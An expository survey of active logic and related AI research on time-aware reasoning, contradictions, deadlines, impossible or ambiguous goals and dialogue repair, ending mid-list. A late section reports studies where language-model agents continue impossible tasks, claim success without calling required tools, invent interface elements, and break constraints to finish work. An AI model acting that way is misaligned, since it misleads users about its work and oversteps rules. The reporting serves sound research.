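Ordinary logic doesn't account for how long a derivation takes. If Destination(parcel1, 12) follows from the delivery robot's beliefs, it follows whether a program needs a millisecond or a month to derive it. A program that reasons this way can't conclude that it has been reasoning for too long, because it doesn't reason about its own use of time. *Active Logics*, by Elgot-Drapkin, Kraus and colleagues, opens with a remark that Jerry Feldman made around 1980: "First-order logic doesn't have a good concept of time." Active logic is the Maryland group's attempt to give logic such a concept. It grew out of step-logic, which Jennifer Elgot-Drapkin developed in her 1988 dissertation.

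### Why inference can't stop for repairs

In *Logic for a Lifetime* (1994), Perlis described what he called the standard model of commonsense reasoning, in which two phases alternate. In the reasoning phase, the reasoner has every conclusion that follows from its premises. In the second phase, which begins when new information arrives, inference stops while a truth-maintenance program like Doyle's updates the beliefs.

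Perlis thought this left out the hard part, which is deciding whether to believe the new information. He would immediately believe a television meteorologist who reported that the temperature had fallen to one degree below zero. He would not believe his four-year-old son's claim that Bill Clinton was six feet eight, because the boy often exaggerated and Perlis would have heard many times about a president that tall. These are commonsense inferences, and a reasoner that has switched off inference to update its premises can't make them.

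A reasoner that updates its beliefs in one phase and draws inferences in another cannot use inference to choose between old and new information, and a faster computer would not change that. Defenders of the standard model treat instant reasoning as an idealisation, like the ideal gas in physics, which real reasoners approach as computers get faster. A designer could put some reasoning into the update phase, but the phases would then no longer be separate, and active logic gives up the separation altogether.

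### The rules

An active logic works in numbered steps. At each step the reasoner has a finite knowledge base, and it applies its rules once to produce the knowledge base for the next step. Anderson and Perlis give four basic rules:

| Rule | At step i | At step i+1 |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | Now(i) | Now(i+1) |
| Modus ponens | A and A → B | B |
| Inheritance | A, provided that ¬A is absent and A is not Now(i) | A |
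| Contradiction | P and ¬P | Contra(i, P, ¬P) |

The clock rule adds a new belief about the present time at every step. Modus ponens derives B from "A" and "if A, then B", but B appears one step later. The inheritance rule carries beliefs forward, and a belief disappears unless some rule carries it forward or derives it again. This is how the reasoner drops the old time and stops using a contradiction. P and ¬P each block the other's inheritance, so both disappear together. Contra(i, P, ¬P) replaces them and records that the reasoner believed both at step i.

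Somebody who has to leave at 11:45 to meet a friend for lunch might believe Now(11:45) → Go(Lunch). If each step takes a minute, this belief has no effect until the clock rule produces Now(11:45), and they conclude Go(Lunch) at 11:46. Real steps are much shorter, perhaps a tenth of a second according to the University of Maryland's *Active Logic, Metacognitive Computation, and Mind*, so a chain of fifty inferences would take five seconds. The reasoner also keeps a history of earlier steps, which it can consult after its current beliefs have changed.

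Anderson, Gomaa and colleagues (2008), in *Active logic semantics for a single agent in a static world*, tightened modus ponens so that the reasoner can't use a premise while its negation is also in the knowledge base. Without this condition, the reasoner could draw one more round of conclusions from P and ¬P before dropping both. They also added introspection rules. If P is in the knowledge base at step i, the reasoner can infer Bel(P, i), "I believed P at step i". If P is absent, it can infer ¬Bel(P, i).

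### A contradiction, step by step

The robot with conflicting reports about a door believes p (the door is open), b (the battery is low) and b → r (if the battery is low, return to base). Here it also believes p → d (if the door is open, plan to drive through it). The robot carries both if-then sentences forward at every step, so the table omits them.

| Step | Knowledge base | What has changed |
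|---|---|---|
| 1 | Now(1), p, b | These are the starting beliefs |
| 2 | Now(2), p, b, d, r, ¬p | Modus ponens gives d and r; the camera reports ¬p |
| 3 | Now(3), b, d, r, Contra(2, p, ¬p) | p and ¬p drop out |
| 4 | Now(4), b, d, r, Contra(2, p, ¬p) | The robot takes a second look at the door |
| 5 | Now(5), b, d, r, Contra(2, p, ¬p), ¬p | The door is shut, so the robot reinstates ¬p |
| 6 | Now(6), b, d, r, Contra(2, p, ¬p), ¬p | Nothing opposes ¬p, so it carries forward |

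The robot keeps r throughout and has no belief about the door at steps 3 and 4, which is what a sensible method should produce. But none of the four rules determines whether the robot should believe p or ¬p, so the results in the table also depend on a procedure for looking again and believing what it sees. Without that procedure, the robot would have no belief about the door from step 3 onwards, only a record of the contradiction.

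A worse problem is that d is still in the knowledge base at step 6. The robot believes that the door is shut and still plans to drive through it. It derived d from p, but the inheritance rule checks only whether ¬d is present, not where d came from. The 2008 semantics permits this because it evaluates each step against the one before, and d at step 6 follows from d at step 5. In 1994 Perlis advised that a reasoner stop trusting the contradictory beliefs and closely implicated data, but neither the 2005 rules nor the 2008 ones provide a way to do this.

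One remedy is to give the robot another belief, ¬p → ¬d, that it should not plan to drive through a shut door. It then derives ¬d at step 6 and notices the contradiction between d and ¬d at step 7. This works only if somebody has thought to supply such a belief. A more general remedy is to record where each conclusion came from. A later program run in *Decision Transformers for Glut Control in the Active Logic Machine* (Brody and Perlis, 2022) shows each sentence with the numbers of its "parents", the sentences that produced it. Some sentences have two separate pairs of parents and should survive if only one pair fails. With this record, the robot could trace d back to p and withdraw d, much as Doyle's system would, but without handing the task to a separate program.

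Repeated derivation can cause trouble too. Suppose the robot had inferred ¬p from a camera reading c and a rule c → ¬p. When p and ¬p drop out of the knowledge base, both premises remain, so modus ponens immediately produces ¬p again. Nothing then contradicts it, so the robot accepts the camera-based conclusion without weighing the evidence. A program can avoid this by applying inference rules only to combinations of sentences that include a newly added one.

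### Turning a missed lunch into a contradiction

Anderson and Perlis use the contradiction rule to detect other kinds of trouble as well. In their example, somebody is waiting at a restaurant for a friend, A, who should arrive at noon. The person expects to see A at 12:00 and has a rule that turns an expectation into an assertion when its time comes:

Expect(x, t) ∧ Now(t) → Assert(x)

The expectation and the rule stay in the knowledge base throughout. The other beliefs change as follows:

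| Time | Other beliefs |
|---|---|
| 11:59 | Now(11:59), ¬See(A) |
| 12:00 | Now(12:00), ¬See(A) |
| 12:01 | Now(12:01), ¬See(A), Assert(See(A)) |
| 12:02 | Now(12:02), ¬See(A), See(A) |
| 12:03 | Now(12:03), Contra(12:02, See(A), ¬See(A)) |

The person can now recognise a missed appointment and telephone A. The method is attractive because one detector can detect many kinds of anomaly. For instance, the driverless vehicle at the fence could expect to move forward within two seconds, and a report that it hadn't would produce a contradiction in the same way.

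This is an odd way to notice an absence, though, because at 12:02 the person briefly believes that A is in view. If they also have a rule to wave when they see A, the tightened version of modus ponens keeps them from waving, because ¬See(A) is also present. But if perception had not supplied ¬See(A), there would be no contradiction, and the unchecked expectation would become a settled belief that A had arrived.

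Anderson and Perlis suggest that an agent should explicitly record when it does not see something it is actively looking for. It also has to replace that record when the situation changes. If it merely adds See(A) to the old ¬See(A), even A arriving on time will produce a contradiction.

### When nothing happens at all

A missed appointment has a set time, but a search that is going nowhere may have no particular moment at which it fails. Anderson and Perlis therefore treat the passing of enough time without progress on a goal as an anomaly in itself. They describe the idea in words, but one could write a rule for it. Let LastProgress(g, s) mean that the robot last got closer to goal g at step s:

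LastProgress(g, s) ∧ Now(t) ∧ t − s > 300 → Stalled(g)

At ten steps a second, the robot concludes after about thirty seconds that work on goal g has stalled. It must then abandon the goal, postpone it or seek help. The 300-step limit can change, so that the robot works longer on an important goal than on a minor one.

The same check can apply to repairs. A repair may fail and cause another anomaly, whose repair also fails, until the system spends all its effort on repairs. Anderson and Perlis point out that some other methods assume that reasoning about one's own reasoning takes very little time, and so don't provide for cases where it takes longer. In active logic, this reasoning takes steps that the clock counts like any others.

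A simple reported example is a program that converses with its user. If the user doesn't answer a question within the expected time, the program repeats it. After several repetitions it asks whether everything is all right, and if there is still no answer, it stops expecting one soon. A fixed instruction to repeat unanswered questions could have kept the program asking forever.

A time limit shows only that a search has taken longer than the system allowed. It can't show that the search will never succeed, which would require a solution to Turing's halting problem, so sometimes the robot will give up just before it would have found the answer. The method also depends on a sensible measure of progress. The number of new conclusions is a poor measure, because a program can keep producing conclusions that don't help with its goal.

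### When thinking uses up the time left

When a goal has a deadline, time spent planning leaves less time to carry out the plan. The University of Maryland's *Publications of Don Perlis* lists papers on this problem from 1990 to 1997 by Sarit Kraus, Madhura Nirkhe, Perlis and others, who called their approach deadline-coupled planning. An active-logic reasoner can estimate how long an unfinished plan would take to carry out, compare that with the time left at the current step, and conclude that the plan is no longer feasible.

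Suppose it is 16:50, the mailroom closes at 17:00, and the robot has a route that takes eight minutes, so it must set off by 16:52. It could look for a quicker route, but examining each alternative takes fifty seconds. After two alternatives it is 16:51:40. Examining a third would last until 16:52:30, so the robot should stop and take the best route it has found.

A planner that read the clock only at the start could go on believing that it had ten minutes left. If it examined all three alternatives and found nothing better, it would reach the mailroom thirty seconds after closing. The robot avoids this by checking, before it examines another route, whether

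current time + time to examine the route + time to carry out the known plan ≤ deadline.

The first term grows while the robot works, and the clock rule keeps it up to date. The result is only as accurate as the estimates. If the corridor is crowded and the eight-minute route takes nine, the robot will still be late.

Logicians had formal ways of reasoning about time long before active logic. Arthur Prior introduced tense logic in the 1950s, and James Allen later used statements of the form Holds(A, t), meaning that A is true at time t. These formalisms can describe what will be true at 17:00, but in them the present doesn't advance while a reasoner works through a proof.

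Anderson and colleagues compare active logic with Cassie, a robot that uses natural language and runs on a reasoning system called SNePS. Cassie also has a moving present, represented by a variable called NOW that changes whenever the robot acts, including when it reasons. The change to NOW happens outside the logic, whereas in active logic the passage of time is itself an inference.

### Looking back instead of ahead

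The checks described so far concern what the reasoner has already done or currently believes. Since the knowledge base is finite at every step, a program can perform these checks by searching it. To find out whether a knowledge base of 10,000 sentences contains ¬P, the program needs at most 10,000 comparisons, and doubling the knowledge base doubles that maximum.

Finding out whether ¬P follows from those sentences is as hard as a full consistency check, and even if a proof exists, finding it may take longer than the robot can wait. So when P arrives, the group's reasoners look only for ¬P itself and leave other consequences to emerge later.

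Looking things up also lets a reasoner draw conclusions from what it doesn't know. Goldberg and Perlis, in *Real-Time Metacognition and Applications*, extend ALMA, the group's main active-logic program, with an operator called neg_int, which checks that a sentence is absent from the knowledge base. With it they can write a default rule:

bird(X) ∧ neg_int("¬flies(X)") → flies(X)

In words, if X is a bird and the knowledge base doesn't contain the sentence "X does not fly", the program concludes that X flies. The quotation marks show that the condition is about a sentence in the knowledge base. Quotation marks normally also separate the X inside them from the X outside, so Goldberg and Perlis add another mark, omitted here, to link the two. When the program applies the rule to Tweety, it then looks for the sentence about Tweety, not one about birds in general.

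This machinery lets an agent correct its own rules. For example, an agent might believe that molluscs have shells, and that cephalopods are molluscs without shells. When told that X is a mollusc, it concludes that X has a shell. It then learns that X is a cephalopod and concludes that X has no shell, so for a moment it believes both. It rejects the conclusion that X has a shell, then changes the rule that produced it so that it doesn't repeat the mistake with other cephalopods. From then on, it infers that a mollusc has a shell only when it has no information to the contrary.

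Looking back does not reveal an indirect contradiction until further inference makes it direct. Anderson and colleagues describe Fred, who believes that John is happy, that John is from the Midwest, and that if John is from the Midwest he is unhappy. A single use of modus ponens exposes the contradiction. The robot zookeeper's 1,001 sentences about its birds are a harder case, because none of the four basic rules will ever turn them into a direct contradiction.

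Anderson and Perlis hope that an indirect contradiction that causes trouble will eventually appear as a direct one. This is plausible when the trouble has consequences that the system monitors. For example, the robot that plans to drive through a shut door will discover a problem when it expects to be on the other side and isn't, but only after it has hit the door.

### What the formal semantics covers

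Classical logic can't describe how the world looks to someone with inconsistent beliefs, because no situation makes them all true. But if Fred has inconsistent beliefs, the world doesn't seem impossible to him until he notices his mistake. Anderson and colleagues model this by supposing that Fred hasn't yet realised that two of his beliefs contain the same statement about John.

Their apperception function attaches numbers to the letters in the knowledge base and treats copies of a letter with different numbers as different letters. Let h mean "John is happy" and m mean "John is from the Midwest". Fred believes h, m and m → ¬h. The function can turn these into h₁, m and m → ¬h₂, which are consistent and imply ¬h₂. At the next step, the contradiction rule ignores the numbers and detects that Fred believes both h and ¬h.

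Some suitable function always exists, because one can give every occurrence of every letter its own number. The definition then discards any direct contradictions and uses only what follows classically from the rest. A set of conclusions about the world counts as a one-step active consequence if all of them follow under the same function.

By this definition, all the rules described earlier are sound, including the tightened modus ponens, and a contradiction doesn't imply everything. If the original knowledge base is consistent and nobody renumbers its letters, its consequences about the world are exactly the classical ones. Beliefs about time behave differently. For example, an agent can soundly infer ¬Now(5) from Now(5), because it is step 6 by the time it reaches the conclusion.

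An earlier version of the semantics removed the numbers after every step. Johan Hovold showed in a 2005 thesis that this made explosion possible again. An agent might start with the inconsistent beliefs a, a → b and ¬b. It can infer b → c from ¬b, for any sentence c, by treating a as a different letter. At the next step it drops that distinction and treats the b in ¬b as different instead. Each step is harmless alone, but c now follows from a, a → b and b → c.

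The 2008 version keeps the numbers permanently, which blocks this argument but can leave the agent able to infer very little. If every occurrence of a letter has a different number, a and a → b no longer share an a, so modus ponens no longer applies. For practical agents, the group therefore proposes going back to removable numbers and leaving out the rule that infers b → c from ¬b. Modus ponens, inheritance, and the rules for time, contradictions and positive introspection are safe together. It was still an open question which larger sets are safe.

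The semantics also covers only one agent, in a world where nothing changes except the agent's beliefs. Its logic is essentially propositional, with no variables, so it can't express the delivery robot's rule for working out a parcel's destination. ALMA does use variables, so its reasoning goes beyond what this semantics establishes. These restrictions are serious for a theory meant to support perturbation tolerance. Anderson and colleagues expected that adding a changing world would be straightforward, but that deciding how long to keep believing a fact would not. Rain now is a good reason to expect rain in five minutes but not tomorrow, while a mountain will stay where it is for a very long time.

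### The flood of conclusions

Working in steps prevents a reasoner from drawing infinitely many conclusions at once, but it can still draw far too many. Brody, Austin and colleagues (2021), in *Using Neural Networks to Control Glut in the Active Logic Machine*, give the example of a round library with one continuous shelf, where every book has a neighbour on each side. Three sentences describe it:

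- book(a)
- book(X) → book(left(X))
- book(X) → book(right(X))

ALMA can apply a rule to a book, and it can also combine two rules into a new one, such as "if X is a book, so is the right-hand neighbour of its left-hand neighbour". It can then combine the new rules with each other. Brody and Perlis ran the same three axioms under different names. Not counting the time, the first step added four sentences and the second added sixteen. They conjecture that the total grows roughly like 2^(2ⁿ), where n is the number of steps. If the additions continued in that pattern, the third step would add 256 sentences, the fourth 65,536 and the fifth more than four billion. Their workstation, which had over 300 gigabytes of memory, crashed after a few steps.

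This growth threatens the protection against hanging. In the original ALMA, a step ends only when the program has made every available inference once. If a step requires billions of inferences, Now(5) may stay in the knowledge base for hours, and the rule for detecting a stalled goal can't apply until the step ends. The program can therefore hang during a step unless it also checks an outside clock.

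Brody and colleagues made each step a single inference and trained a small neural network to choose which one to make. The network assigns a priority between 0 and 1 to each pair of sentences that might combine, where a lower number means a higher priority. The program discards pairs above a chosen threshold and takes the lowest-numbered pair that remains. It always applies the clock rule, regardless of priority.

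Their first experiment concerned pairs of sentences that look as if they might combine but don't. For example, the rule f(X, 0) → g(X) doesn't combine with the fact f(a, 1), because 0 and 1 don't match. The researchers gave ALMA a rule and a set of observations from which 100 conclusions followed. With random priorities, it made fewer than 50 successful inferences while the queue of possible pairs grew rapidly. After training, it made more than 90 and the queue quickly shrank. The test was limited, since an ordinary algorithm can determine whether two sentences combine, and the researchers used one to label the training data. The network learned to predict that algorithm's answer with little computation, but it didn't learn to judge whether a conclusion was useful.

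Recognizing which inferences are useful is the harder problem. A robot looking for a book can waste a lot of time drawing valid conclusions about the lamp and the table. The 2021 team tried to train a network to select useful inferences by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. They rewarded it for each appearance of the word "right" in new sentences about the library. The network evaluated each pair without access to the rest of the knowledge base, and Brody and Perlis described the result as success with a limited form of the problem.

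Their own 2022 study fine-tuned a small version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, on 4,000 randomly generated runs of six steps each. When they asked it for a total reward of 6, it produced a valid sequence that was not in the training data. They then asked for 22, one more than the highest total in the training data. The model wasted its first move, applied the same rule at every later step, and often predicted the rewards wrongly. Every inference it chose was valid, but validity had not been a problem with the library either.

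More recent work on active logic includes agents that act as well as reason. The publication list of Darsana Josyula of Bowie State University, one of Perlis's long-standing collaborators, includes a 2023 paper with Anthony Herron on how an active-logic agent can avoid futilely repeating an action, and a June 2025 paper on changing the behaviour of physical robots.

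## What should a system do when a goal becomes impossible or ambiguous?

A time limit can make the delivery robot stop working on Delivered(parcel1), but what it should do next with the parcel depends on why it failed. There may be no plan that gets the parcel to Lee, or there may be one that the robot hasn't found yet. The robot may also have two good plans, one for each of two people called Lee, and be unable to tell which Lee the sender meant. More computing time helps only if there is a plan still to find. If there are two Lees, the robot would do better to ask the sender.

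### Finding no plan, and proving that there is none

Suppose the building has only a mailroom, a corridor and room 12, whose locked door opens with a key card. The robot can move between adjoining rooms, pick things up, put them down, and unlock the door if it is in the corridor with the card. It starts in the mailroom with the parcel beside it. The robot can be in any of the three places. The parcel and the card can each be in any of those places or in the robot's grip, and the door can be locked or unlocked, so there are 3 × 4 × 4 × 2 = 96 states.

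If the card is in the mailroom, the shortest plan has six actions: pick up the card, pick up the parcel, enter the corridor, unlock the door, enter room 12, and put down the parcel. A planner that considers only plans of up to five actions will fail. It will fail in the same way if somebody has locked the card inside room 12, when no plan of any length would work, so its failure doesn't prove that the goal is impossible.

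A planner can prove that a goal is impossible by listing every state it can reach. With the card inside room 12, the robot can only be in the mailroom or the corridor, and the parcel can only be in one of those or in the robot's grip. That gives six states, and every available action leads from one of them to another. None of the six has the parcel in room 12, so no plan exists. A search with a depth limit can also prove impossibility if the limit is high enough. The shortest plan never visits a state twice, so with 96 states a limit of 95 actions is enough.

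An exhaustive search would have revealed McCarthy's mistake about five missionaries and five cannibals with a boat that holds three. Such a search is feasible because the puzzle has at most 6 × 6 × 2 = 72 states. Larger problems are much harder, because each extra yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a plan exists, in the standard form of the planning problem, is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general method for problems of this kind.

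Planners therefore use shortcuts. A common one is to assume that a fact, once true, stays true, so that the robot can count as being in the mailroom and the corridor at once. This can make goals easier to reach but never harder, so a goal that is out of reach in the simplified problem is also out of reach in the original. In the case of the locked-in card, the first pass adds the facts that the robot is in the corridor and that it holds the parcel. The second pass adds that the parcel is in the corridor, and the third adds nothing. The planner has shown, without listing any states, that the robot can't unlock the door without the card or get the card without unlocking the door.

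The shortcut misses some impossible goals. If the robot must make two trips but has only enough charge for one, the simplified problem still has a solution, because the charge never runs out in that version. The planner then needs a different simplification, such as one that tracks only the charge and the number of trips.

Any such proof applies only to the planner's description of the world. This description leaves out Lee, who could open the door from inside if the robot knocked. Adding knocking as an action makes the problem solvable. A proof of impossibility is a good reason for the robot to stop planning with the actions it knows about, but a weaker reason to tell the sender that the parcel can't be delivered.

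### Choosing a response

The robot has several options besides further search:

| Response | When it makes sense | For the parcel |
|---|---|---|
| Replan | The goal still stands and only one step has failed | Take the other lift |
| Relax the goal | Part of the result is still worth having | Deliver at six instead of five |
| Replace the goal | The reason behind it can be served another way, or something more urgent has come up | Lee has left, so take the parcel to Lee's successor |
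| Ask | Somebody can answer in time, and a mistake would cost more than a question | Ask the sender which Lee |
| Postpone or give up | Nobody can help, and further attempts would hold up other work | Return the parcel to the mailroom |

Perlis, Purang and colleagues illustrate two of these in *Modeling Time and Meta-Reasoning in Dialogue via Active Logic* with a drive to the airport. Like the robot with the mailroom about to close, the driver has no time to finish comparing routes, and settles for any that will probably work. This relaxes the goal from the best route to an adequate one. Then a tyre goes flat. Finishing the route plan would now be pointless, so the driver temporarily replaces the goal with getting the car moving again.

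When none of its stored remedies fits, a system needs a fallback. Anderson and Perlis list asking for help, trial and error, putting the problem on hold, giving up, and ignoring it. Trial and error is sensible when mistakes do little harm and can be undone. The robot can try one lift after another, but it shouldn't give a confidential parcel to each person named Lee in turn.

### Forming new goals

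A planner normally receives its goals from outside. In goal-driven autonomy, an agent can also form goals of its own in response to surprises. Matthew Molineaux, Matthew Klenk and David Aha set out the usual four steps in 2010. Suppose the robot is taking the parcel down a corridor and finds water on the floor:

1. It detects a discrepancy, because it expected the floor to be dry.
2. It looks for an explanation. Someone may have spilled a bucket, or a pipe may be leaking. A second reading shows the water spreading, which favours the pipe.
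3. It forms a new goal, that the caretaker should know about the leak.
4. It manages its set of goals. It decides to call the caretaker first and then deliver the parcel by another route.

An agent that only replanned would have taken the other route and left the pipe leaking.

The Maryland researchers took up this idea in MIDCA, the Metacognitive Integrated Dual-Cycle Architecture, which Perlis and Cox described in 2012 as a long-term project they had just begun. Its first cycle has six phases: perceive, interpret, evaluate, intend, plan and act. The interpret phase covers the first three steps of goal-driven autonomy. The evaluate phase checks which goals the agent has achieved, and the intend phase chooses which remaining goals to pursue now. A second cycle has similar phases but works on a record of the first cycle's reasoning. If the planner keeps failing on the same goal, for instance,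 the second cycle can treat that as a discrepancy and change the goal or the planning method.

MIDCA's developers have tested it in a version of the blocks world, a standard toy problem in which a program stacks blocks. In their version, the blocks form houses and sometimes catch fire. An agent can put out each fire and go back to building, or it can work out that an arsonist is responsible and adopt the goal of catching them.

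The benefit of forming new goals depends heavily on the quality of the agent's explanation. Suppose, for illustration, that the houses need 200 steps of building, a fire breaks out every ten steps, and putting one out takes four. An agent that puts out fires without addressing their cause has six steps in ten left for building, so it finishes after about 333 steps. If the agent first spends thirty steps catching the arsonist, and another 12 putting out the three fires that start in the meantime, it can then build without interruption and finish after 242. But if the real cause is faulty wiring, the thirty steps are wasted and the fires continue.

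### Which train is the Boston train?

An ambiguous goal can be achievable under every reading. The Maryland group's main example came from TRAINS-96, a program from the University of Rochester. *The Design and Implementation of the TRAINS-96 System* (Ferguson, Allen and colleagues, 1996) describes it as a planning assistant for routing problems. Users could speak or type to it, and it displayed trains moving on a map.

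A user says, "Send the Boston train to New York." The program sends a train. The user says, "No, send the Boston train to New York."

Taken literally, the user has cancelled a request and then made it again. Perlis and colleagues point out that the "no" corrects what the program did in between, which was to send the wrong train, and is neither a change of mind nor a self-contradiction. TRAINS-96 could not work this out. It treated the cancellation and the new command as two separate changes to the user's plan, so it recalled the train and then sent the same one again, however often the user objected. This approach worked well when the user named a different train after the "no".

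In *Representations of Dialogue State for Domain and Task Independent Meta-Dialogue*, Traum, Andersen and colleagues replaced TRAINS-96's dialogue manager with one that ran on active logic. Suppose two trains, Metroliner and Bullet, are at Boston. The paper traces a run with Toronto and Montreal instead, but the steps would be the same.

1. The program finds two candidates for "the Boston train" and no reason to prefer either, so it takes the first on its list. It records move(Metroliner, New York) as the user's intention and sends Metroliner.
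2. When the user says "no", the program adds ¬move(Metroliner, New York). This directly contradicts the recorded intention, so it sets both sentences aside. A further rule reinstates the newer one.
3. The user repeats the request. There are still two candidates, but the program now believes that Metroliner should not go to New York, so it sends Bullet.
4. If the user rejects Bullet too, no candidates are left, and the program asks the user to specify the train by name. A name overrides the earlier rejections.

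This repair is possible because the program keeps six records of each request and its response. Traum and colleagues also suggest a question for each, in case that is where the trouble lies:

| Record | Contents in the example | Possible question |
|---|---|---|
| L-req, the literal request | The words the user said | What was the third word? |
| I-req, the interpreted request | Move a train connected with Boston to New York | Is Metroliner an engine? |
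| D-req, the disambiguated request | Move Metroliner to New York | Which train did you mean? |
| P-act, the plan | The track Metroliner will take | Is it all right to go through Albany? |
| E-act, the action | The commands that moved the train | Now, or after Bullet has gone through? |
| O-act, the observation | Evidence that the action did what the user wanted | Is it there now? |

If the program had kept only D-req, the second request would have looked unrelated to the first. Because it also kept I-req, it can detect that "the Boston train" was ambiguous and that it may have chosen the wrong train.

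The program took some shortcuts. It always translated "the Boston train" as the train at Boston, although the phrase could also mean the train from Boston. On the map Traum and colleagues use to introduce the problem, Northstar is at Boston, and Metroliner has travelled from there to Albany. The program could choose between two trains at Boston, but if the user rejected Northstar, it would have had to ask the user. It also assumed that "no" always referred to whatever came immediately before. The researchers had tested the program only informally, so they had not measured how often users got the right train.

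Sometimes the user makes the mistake. The display identified trains by colour instead of name, so a user who asked for Metroliner might see the right train move, think it was the wrong one, and say, "No, send Metroliner." Choosing another train would make things worse, so the program should ask what the user means.

### Whether to ask, and what to do if nobody answers

Traum and colleagues suggest that a program should decide whether to guess or ask by considering how likely a guess is to be wrong and how hard it would be to correct. One way to apply this is to compare times. If p is the probability of a wrong guess, m the time needed to correct it and q the time a question takes, the program should ask when p × m > q. Suppose a request could equally well refer to either of two trains, so p is ½. If a question takes the user five seconds and recalling a simulated train takes six, guessing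 loses only three seconds on average, so the program should guess. If a real freight train takes two hours to recall, the program should ask. The comparison assumes that the user will notice a wrong guess and can answer the question.

The user may also have left the room. ALFRED, a later dialogue program from the same group, repeats an unanswered question, then asks whether everything is all right, and finally stops expecting a reply. It moves on from repeating the question because it monitors whether its remedies are working. But when it stops waiting, it still doesn't have the user's answer about which train to send. A sensible program would keep the request on hold until the user returns. If the train had to leave soon and was easy to call back, the program could send its best guess and tell the user it had done so.

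### What language-model agents do

Researchers have recently begun to test the same abilities in agents built on large language models, which carry out tasks by calling software tools. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, made 1,036 impossible tasks by removing tools from possible ones. They ran three strong models on the original tasks and removed the tools that appeared in every successful run. They then instructed nine models to judge whether each task was feasible and to stop if it wasn't.

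Averaged over four datasets, the models wrongly continued with between 23.5 per cent (GPT-5.5) and 73.9 per cent (Qwen3.5-9B) of the impossible tasks. Models that did well on possible tasks did not always recognise impossible ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest success rate on the original tasks, 59.6 per cent, but continued with 54.6 per cent of the impossible ones. Failed attempts used 2.3 to 5 times as much text as stopping early.

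Qwen3.5-122B continued on 57.8 per cent of the impossible tasks when it worked alone, but on only 2.6 per cent when it planned and GPT-OSS-120B carried out the plan. Cheng and colleagues suggest that dividing the work helps because the planner has to list the capabilities a task requires before either model calls a tool, which exposes the missing ones. However, a pair that refused every task would score zero on this measure, so the lower figure is an improvement only if the pair still attempts the tasks it can do.

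Some agents that continued also produced an answer. Cheng and colleagues classify many of these cases as successful completions and suspect that the models had memorised the answers from public datasets. Their counts match the total number of wrong continuations in each dataset, so they don't establish how many answers were correct. In 91 of 100 such cases that they checked manually, the agent gave a final answer without calling any of the required tools, which a user would take as a claim of success. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) describes similar behaviour in agents with unachievable goals. These agents may invent buttons that aren't on the screen, skip the impossible step, or report success too early.

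Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied unclear tasks in *AM-Bench*. They wrote six variants of each of 48 tasks, making the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. They tested five models with each of four harnesses, the software that supplies a model with information and carries out its tool calls. They ran each original task and variant three times per combination of model and harness, for a total of 20,160 runs.

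Unclear goals reduced the share of completed tasks by 57.2 percentage points. Some of those agents had sensibly asked for information and were still waiting, because nobody answered questions in this experiment. Unclear constraints had a more worrying effect, reducing completion by only 2.1 points but compliance with the intended constraints by 73. The agents usually finished the work but broke a rule. Half of these variants never stated the rule, so the drop reflects the danger of leaving rules unstated as well as the agents' carelessness. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the agents' questions would let them finish much of the incomplete work but would prevent few of the violations.

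*AM-Bench* also found that the rate of asking varied more between harnesses than between models. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) reports a similar effect for agents that manage software systems. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in the Codex harness as in the OpenCode harness, perhaps because Codex offers an explicit tool for asking the user. Designers may therefore be able to make an existing model ask more often by giving it an obvious way to do so. When the agents in that study stopped, they either asked a question or failed silently, and almost never refused.

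*Asking What Matters* (2026) found that on programming tasks, performance often levelled off or fell as agents asked more questions, while the burden on the user increased. Agents also have to recognise when a request is clear enough to act on. *CLEAT* (2026) reports an agent trained to do this, which asked about 85.6 per cent of vague instructions and made the right decision on 83.95 per cent of vague and clear ones together. An agent that asked about every instruction would score 100 per cent on the first measure but would bother users with unnecessary questions. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of research agents, counts stating an assumption and proceeding as a separate response. This may well be the best response when drafting a report, because the user can correct the assumption afterwards, but it is less suitable for deleting files.

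### Dropping a goal that somebody still wants

A system that can change its goals may abandon one that its user still cares about. People checked 283 of the tasks that Cheng and colleagues had meant to be impossible, and confirmed that 268 were. An agent that stopped on the other fifteen would have given up too soon, because the remaining tools could still do the job, even though all three strong models had used the missing ones.

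The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that intentions are useful to agents with limited time for thought because they resist reconsideration. But in simulations that David Kinny and Michael Georgeff published in 1991, agents that rarely reconsidered their intentions did better only when the world changed slowly, and those that reconsidered often did better when it changed fast. The Maryland group addressed reconsideration with active logic in *Metacognition for dropping and reconsidering intentions* (Josyula, Anderson and Perlis, 2005), and later with formal postulates for adding and removing desires and intentions. Perlis and Cox noted in 2012 that researchers had studied belief revision at length but had published very little on revising desires and intentions.

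For the delivery robot, much of the risk comes from treating all goals alike. The robot itself chose to take the left-hand lift, so it can drop that goal without telling anyone. But the goal Delivered(parcel1) came from the sender, so if the robot can't achieve it, the robot can suspend it, record the reason (the card is locked in room 12) and tell the sender. When somebody opens the door, the reason no longer holds and the robot can resume the delivery. Doyle's system kept the same kind of record for beliefs. Keeping one for goals has little downside, provided that the robot notices when the reason no longer holds.

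A system can also pursue a goal too rigidly, like the agents that broke a constraint to finish their work. Relaxing a deadline is usually safer than relaxing a restriction on what the system may do, especially when the user can see that the deadline has slipped. If room 12 is locked at five o'clock, the robot can leave the parcel at reception and send a message, but it shouldn't force the door to deliver on time.

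## How can a system handle typing errors, unknown words and changed notation?

The delivery robot has to read what people and other programs have written before it can pursue a goal or ask about it. A misspelt entry such as Ofice(Lee, 14) can stop a delivery even when nothing is wrong with the door, the map or the sender's request.

### Input that breaks the rules of the notation

A formal language has rules about which strings of symbols are sentences, and a reasoner's inference rules apply only to sentences. If the clerk forgets the last bracket and types "Office(Lee, 14", the string is neither true nor false and can't be added to the knowledge base. The robot can't even record that the clerk made a mistake, because the record would have to contain the faulty string.

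In a footnote to their list of repairs, Anderson and Perlis point out that whatever notation a designer chooses, incoming data may use a different one or contain errors. It is therefore unclear how a fixed notation could represent that data usefully. They treat this as part of a wider mismatch problem. People can write down the same circumstance in indefinitely many ways, and a system that uses one set of representational conventions (agreed ways of writing facts down) may not recognise expressions that follow another.

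Their way out is to let the system treat expressions as objects that it can reason about. For the robot, this could work as follows:

1. The clerk typed "Ofice(Lee, 14)".
2. "Ofice" is not in the robot's vocabulary.
3. "Office" is in the vocabulary and differs from "Ofice" by one letter.
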